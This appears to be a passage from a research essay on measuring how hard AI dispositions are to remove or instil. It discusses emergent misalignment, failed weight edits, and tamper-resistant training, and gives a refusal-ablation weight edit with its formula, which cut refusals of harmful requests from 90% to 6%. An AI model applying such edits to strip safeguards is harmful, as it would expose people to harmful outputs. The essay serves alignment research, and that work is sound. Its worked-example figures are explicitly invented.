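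That ratio isn't a fair comparison. The 6,000 is the size of the dataset, and a smaller one might have been enough, whereas the 120 comes from checking the model throughout the retraining. *An Emergent Mirage* gives another reason for caution, since it traced some apparently instant realignment to differences in the length of the examples. The retraining also returned GPT-4o to behaviour that its developers had already trained into it extensively. Ji and colleagues' argument would predict a fast return for that reason alone, without reference to complexity.

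There are also signs that removing a disposition and instilling it use different parts of the model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that had become less active in misaligned models. Strengthening some of these features made the models behave well again, but weakening many of the most effective ones in the original model did little to misalign it. Strengthening a feature can thus remove a disposition even when weakening it does little to instil that disposition.

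### Editing the weights after training

Nadaf tried three edits to remove emergent misalignment from the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and all of them failed. If the misalignment were a separable addition, someone who had located it should be able to cut it out.

One edit was meant to isolate and delete the standing tendency to misbehave while preserving the ability to portray a bad character when asked. It weakened the ability more than the tendency. This was the weakest of the tests statistically, and it can't rule out a small selective effect.

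Nadaf also subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona directions. That part made up only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce the broad misalignment in any of the three fine-tuned models tested.

The last edit erased the persona directions from the matrices that write to the model's internal activity. Nadaf then tested whether the disposition was gone or only hidden by adding the persona directions back to the activity in increasing doses and recording the dose at which misalignment returned. The test is much like a relearning attack but involves no training. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing it back should have taken a larger dose than in the unedited model, but misalignment returned at the same dose, 0.15. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside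 the space that the edit had erased.

These three failures are weak evidence about how long the shortest successful edit is, and a short one may still exist. All three edits used directions that Nadaf had found in the model's activity, and in the weights those directions overlap with misalignment no more than expected by chance. Fine-tuning had concentrated its changes in another set of weight directions, which Nadaf did not try to edit after training. The study also covers only one model, and in Nadaf's own training runs on that model, insecure code did not produce more misaligned answers than the security-course version.

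They are better evidence about separability, particularly alongside Nadaf's interventions during training. Removing the persona directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. In a separate experiment, Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weight directions where misalignment is concentrated. This reduced misalignment somewhat but also damaged the model's ability to portray a competent villain on request. In this model, the disposition seems to share much of its machinery with a capability. If so, the 40-bit filter that one instruction can delete is a poor description of the disposition, and part of the cost of any clean removal would come from preserving or rebuilding the capability.

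### Recovery without reversal

Even when fine-tuning does remove a disposition, it may not take out what someone put in. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this with an edit whose exact form they knew. They found the direction in each model's activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and changed the weights so that they wrote little or nothing along it. If d is that direction, with length one, and W is a weight matrix, the full version of the edit is

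new W = W − d(dᵀW)

The edit instils a disposition to comply. Across five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%.

Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They estimate that about 0.1% of its answers are refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, so training undid 69% of the edit's effect on average. One model, SOLAR-10.7B, refused slightly more often than it had before the edit.

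To see whether training had reversed the edit, they measured how strongly the weights wrote along d at each stage:

share restored = (strength after fine-tuning − strength after the edit) ÷ (original strength − strength after the edit)

If fine-tuning had worked by reversing the edit, the share restored should have been roughly as large as the behavioural recovery. It averaged 0.4% over all 20 runs, some of which used reinforcement learning or an edit that shortened answers. In the runs where refusals came back, it was about 1%, and it never exceeded 2%. Fine-tuning did change the weights along d more than along random directions, but this change was nearly at right angles to the one that would have undone the edit.

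The training data seem to have mattered more than the edit. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset, which pushed the model to refuse much less often, raised the refusal rate only from 6% to 7%, so the edit looked durable here even though it had looked fragile under the other training procedure. Because the two procedures used different data and settings, the comparison doesn't show which method does more to undo the edit.

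Glass and colleagues did not identify how the refusals came back. The models may have used other circuits that were already there, or training may have built new ones. In either case, fine-tuning produced a third model, C, which behaves much like the original model A but has different weights. The chain rule relates the edit from A to B to the edit from B back to A, and says nothing directly about C. Since someone removing a disposition will accept any model that behaves as required,

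ideal removal cost ≤ K(A | B)

The cost can be far below this limit if some other model with the right behaviour is easier to reach. The same is true of instilling the disposition, since any model that has it will do. Because the equation holds for two particular sets of weights and fine-tuning experiments only target behaviour, even an experimenter who found the shortest edit in each direction could not be sure that the difference between their lengths was the complexity of the disposition.

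Examining the weights after training may not reveal what the training instilled either. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, compared the directions in which different kinds of training change a model's weights. Alignment training favoured certain directions, but so did late pretraining and every training objective they tried from the same starting point. The pattern reflected the stage of training rather than its objective.

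Glass and colleagues' result also makes it harder to measure how much training it takes to instil a disposition. Their edited models refused only 6% of harmful requests, so judging by their behaviour, they lacked the disposition to refuse. But training on a dataset in which about one answer in a thousand was a refusal restored most of it. If the models still contained most of the mechanism for refusing, this is the amount of training needed to reconnect that mechanism, and a model that had never learned to refuse might need much more.

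## Designing a measurement that hardening does not distort

The amount of training needed to change a disposition can rise because someone rescaled the weights, and it can look low because training only had to reconnect a mechanism that was still there. An experimenter could try to avoid these errors by studying only unhardened models, by taking the easiest of many ways to make the change, by counting bits instead of steps, or by measuring what it takes to instil the disposition in a common starting model. Each fix handles only some of the counterexamples, so a good measurement has to combine them.

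### Using only unhardened models

Excluding hardened models doesn't make the experiment more expensive, and it removes TAR and spectral deformation from the comparison. But it requires knowing how each model was trained, and outsiders often don't know this. A more serious problem is that ordinary training may harden dispositions by accident.

There is good evidence that this happens with capabilities. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, trained them on texts about music until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some of the models had already seen part of the music data during pretraining. All the models predicted music about equally well before the chemistry fine-tuning, but those that had seen more of the music data during pretraining forgot less afterwards.

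The total amount of music data doesn't explain this. When the researchers held it fixed and moved some of it from the later stage into pretraining, the models were worse at music before the chemistry training but retained more after it. Early exposure also helped with instruction following, which is closer to a disposition. So two models that behave alike can differ in how well their behaviour survives further training, even if nobody has hardened either.

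Feng, Ghosal and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified two-layer network. If the network is trained on music early, it develops features that only music uses, whereas if it is trained on music late, it adjusts features that other subjects share, and training on chemistry then overwrites them. Chemistry texts don't activate the music-only features, so their gradient there is zero. But an attack on the network's knowledge of music would use music texts, which activate those features. Early exposure may therefore protect a behaviour much better from unrelated training than from training that targets it.

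For safety training, the evidence is less clear. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful texts to the pretraining of 1.7-billion-parameter models, starting at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. The starting point affected how safe the models were after later training on maths problems, and 20% was among the better choices under ordinary sampling. But an earlier start also meant more safety data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

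Repetition might make a disposition easier to remove. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, models trained on more examples of good behaviour lost it faster. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a "rebound force" that pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour and is stronger when its output distribution is narrow. Training on thousands of similar refusals would plausibly narrow that distribution. The length of pretraining matters too. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extending it can make a model adapt less well and become more fragile when its weights change.

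A fair comparison therefore requires unhardened models that also learned their dispositions at the same stage of training and from similar amounts of data. The experimenter would usually have to train these models specially.

### Taking the cheapest of many methods

If one optimiser fails to change a model and another succeeds, the success is better evidence of how hard the change is. Measuring difficulty by the least fine-tuning needed across many methods removes most of TAR's apparent strength and all failures due to a badly chosen learning rate. It also corrects for spectral deformation, provided one of the methods undoes the rescaling.

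The smallest amount of fine-tuning found to remove a disposition depends on how thoroughly the experimenter searched. The best of 40 attempts will usually beat the best of five, so every model needs the same search. This takes a lot of compute. Hossain and colleagues' design, with nine attacks, 40 combinations of settings and 21 models, requires 7,560 runs.

Finding the fine-tuning method that takes the least effort also requires choosing a unit of effort. Counting steps may favor whichever method uses the largest batches. Counting computing time makes a model built from a hundred thin layers, like the one Sakamoto and colleagues made, look resistant because each step takes so long.

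Even with a perfect search, removal is a poor measure of complexity for a separable disposition. By the chain rule, deleting such a disposition takes almost no information, however complex it is. A better search therefore gives a more accurate estimate of the information needed for removal, but that estimate is less informative about complexity.

### Counting bits instead of steps

A count of bits ignores the number of steps and the time they take, so spectral deformation increases the count only by the few instructions needed to reverse it. Thin layers are harder to deal with because Sakamoto and colleagues' model also needed more training text than the original. It would still look more complex unless someone found a program shorter than one that stores the text.

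Donoway and colleagues' excess description length takes little compute to measure. It is the number of bits in the training data from which the model learns something general, but it can mislead about dispositions in two ways.

The measurement includes the bits needed to learn a format. If the new answers all begin with an unfamiliar phrase, the first few examples add many bits unrelated to the model's disposition. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, or putting all answers into a standard form. The standard form is safer for refusals, because scoring only the first few words would miss any change later in the answer.

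It also depends on how often the disposition matters. If a rule saves Δ bits on each input it applies to, and those inputs make up a share π of the total, then learning it improves the average prediction by

π × Δ bits per example

Suppose a model learns to refuse requests about pathogens, and this saves 5 bits on each such request. The average gain is 2.5 bits per example if half of the test requests are about pathogens, but only 0.05 bits if one in a hundred is. The rule is the same in both cases, so the gains from two dispositions are comparable only if the inputs that trigger them are equally common in the test.

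The alternative is to search for the shortest program, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do for tasks. This takes much more work, because the search has to cover prompts, training data and adapters. It also requires deciding what counts towards the program's length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave out the procedure that found the program and the code of standard Python libraries, so a behaviour that a library function provides will look simpler than one that needs its own code.

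Neither count repairs the removal direction, where a short program shows only that complying is simple.

### Instilling each disposition in the same model

The remaining fix is to avoid fine-tuning the hardened weights, so that rescaling them can't affect the result. The experimenter instead takes one starting model that lacks the dispositions and measures how hard it is to make that model behave like each of the models being compared, for instance by training it on their answers. The simplicity argument is also about instilling dispositions rather than removing them.

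Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues similarly use ease of learning to explain which disposition training selects in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but it often becomes misaligned in general. They could produce the narrow disposition by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. They argue that training tends to produce the general one because it is more efficient, achieving a lower loss for the size of the change, and more stable, meaning the loss rises less when they perturb the solution.

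The general disposition plausibly also has the shorter description, since "give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice, but only about medicine". If so, the disposition that is easier to instil is also simpler, as the proxy claim predicts. But efficiency and stability aren't lengths, and rescaling the weights can change efficiency without changing the function. In the four-weight model, raising output A from 1 to 1.01 requires a weight change of size 0.007 when both of A's weights are 1, but only 0.0001 when they are 100 and 0.01. The rescaling makes output A seem about 70 times as efficient to change. Soligo and colleagues' comparison is less exposed to this problem than a comparison between models, because both dispositions are in the same model and a rescaling could reverse the result only by affecting them differently.

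In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf found that the weight directions most involved in misalignment had about seven times the curvature of random ones. Nadaf had looked for a misalignment direction in which the starting model's loss is flat, meaning that the weights can move along it with little effect on the loss, and found none. Such a direction could have explained why general misalignment is easy to learn.

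The form of the training data also affects how easily the disposition appears. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Presenting the same content as code rather than advice lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also question whether there is a single general disposition to measure. In an Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

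The starting model matters just as much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining included extra documents about misbehaving AIs. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned option in 51% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for an ordinary model. After identical post-training, it was the less misaligned of the two, so the same training had improved it more. Measurements of how much training it takes to instil a disposition are therefore comparable only when they start from exactly the same weights.

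If a suitable checkpoint exists, this repair takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. If the disposition might come from pretraining, a model that never had it requires a new pretraining run, which took about 20,000 H100 hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining*. Adding documents late in training may be a way to produce models with and without a disposition using less compute. When *Alignment Pretraining* added documents about well-behaved AIs only in the final billion tokens, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. A billion tokens is about 1/550 of the full run, so this stage should take around 40 H100 hours.

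### A procedure

The repairs fit together in the following order.

1. **Fix the behaviour and the target score.** Choose the test requests, the share of each kind, and the scoring rule before any training. Li and colleagues found that a model became more misaligned on prompts that resembled its training data, so an experimenter who picks the prompts afterwards can make a disposition look easy or hard to instil. If another model does the scoring, compare it with human judgement. In their study, the correlation between the two was only about 0.6. Record the whole curve of score against cost, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of target.

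2. **Match capabilities.** The models should do equally well on general tests and on any knowledge the new behaviour requires. Otherwise part of the cost goes into teaching new skills. Set a limit on how much general ability a successful run may destroy.

3. **Prepare the controls.** One is a model that never had the disposition, which also serves as the common starting point. Another is a rescaled copy of one of the models, with identical outputs. A run on harmless data is useful too. When Nadaf trained a model on bad advice from four fields, the log-probability of misaligned answers rose by 128.2 nats, but an equal amount of harmless data raised it by 115.2. Without the harmless run, nearly all of that rise would have looked like an effect of the bad advice.

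4. **Search equally hard on every model.** Use the same set of methods, learning rates and random seeds, and continue slow runs until they reach the target. Report runs that diverge separately from runs that are merely slow. Match the length and format of the training answers in both directions, to avoid false reversals like those in *An Emergent Mirage*.

5. **Measure both directions.** Remove the disposition from each model, and instil it in the starting model by training on each model's answers. Then remove it again from these copies. If a model takes far more training to change than its copy does, the difference probably comes from how its weights are arranged and not from its behaviour.

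6. **Look for the shortest description.** Search for the shortest prompt, adapter or compressed dataset that produces each change. Methods other than fine-tuning can remain cheap on hardened models, so the search should include them. Prompts have a further advantage here. They work only through the function that the model computes, so a function-preserving change can't make the shortest successful prompt any longer.

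### A worked example

Upper bounds alone can't prove that one disposition is more complex than another, but an experimenter can give a model a disposition whose complexity has a known minimum. The experimenter tosses a coin for each of 20,000 test requests to decide whether the model should refuse it, then trains the model to follow those decisions.

If the starting model was finished before the coin tosses, the chance that any given program matches at least 95% of the list is at most 2^−14,272. (The exponent is 20,000 × (1 − 0.2864), where 0.2864 is the entropy in bits of an event with probability 5%.) There are fewer than 2^14,200 programs shorter than 14,200 bits, so the chance that at least one of them matches that well is less than 2^−72. A random list isn't a natural disposition, but it tests whether a measurement can detect a complex one.

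The figures below are invented. All four models have the same capabilities, and the starting model refuses nothing. "Plain" learned to refuse dangerous requests through ordinary fine-tuning. "Rescaled" is Plain with its weights rescaled, and "Hardened" is Plain after tamper-resistant training. "Random list" follows the coin tosses. A removal succeeds if the model then answers 95% of the requests it used to refuse, and an instilling program succeeds if it matches 95% of the model's decisions on the 20,000 requests. Step counts are for the best method and learning rate found.

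| Model (invented data) | Steps to remove refusals | Steps to remove them from a copy | Shortest removal program found (bits) | Shortest instilling program found (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 40 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Rescaled | 900 | 40 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Hardened | 300 | 45 | 4,100 | 4,600 |
| Random list | 30 | 30 | 3,900 | 90,000 |

Each entry in the two step columns requires 75 runs, from five methods, five learning rates and three seeds, so the two columns require 600 runs in total. This total does not include the searches for short programs.

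If we measure complexity by the number of fine-tuning steps needed to remove a disposition, Rescaled has the most complex disposition, followed by Hardened, Plain and Random list. If we measure it by the bits needed to instil the disposition, Random list has the most complex one, followed by Hardened, with Plain and Rescaled tied for last.

The control shows that the ranking based on the original models is the one to distrust. Plain and Rescaled give the same answer to every request, yet Rescaled takes 22 times as many steps to change. Hardened takes 300 steps, only 7.5 times as many as Plain, so that gap could also arise without any difference in behaviour. The copies support this conclusion, because a copy of Hardened loses its refusals in 45 steps. Nearly all the extra steps Hardened needed therefore went into overcoming the arrangement of its weights.

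The removal programs are all about 4,000 bits long, and most of that would be the script that loads the model and applies a prompt. Random list has the shortest program, although its disposition is by far the most complex. To remove that disposition, a program only has to make the model answer everything, so it doesn't need to specify which requests were on the list.

Only the last column, together with the coin tosses, supports a firm conclusion about complexity. The complexity of Plain's disposition is at most 4,400 bits, and that of Random list's is, except with negligible probability, at least 14,200 bits. Random list's disposition is therefore more complex than Plain's in the programming language used for both, although it took fewer steps to change. Hardened and Plain can't be ranked, because the 200-bit gap between their upper bounds could come from a slightly luckier search.

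If the last model had learned a natural disposition instead of a random list, there would be no lower bound, and the 90,000 bits would show only that nobody had found a shorter program. The experimenter could strengthen the case by giving several people the same budget to search for one and reporting the best score achieved by any program under 4,400 bits. If all of those programs fell well short of the target, that would be reasonable evidence that the disposition was more complex than Plain's, although someone could still overturn it by finding a short prompt that reached the target.
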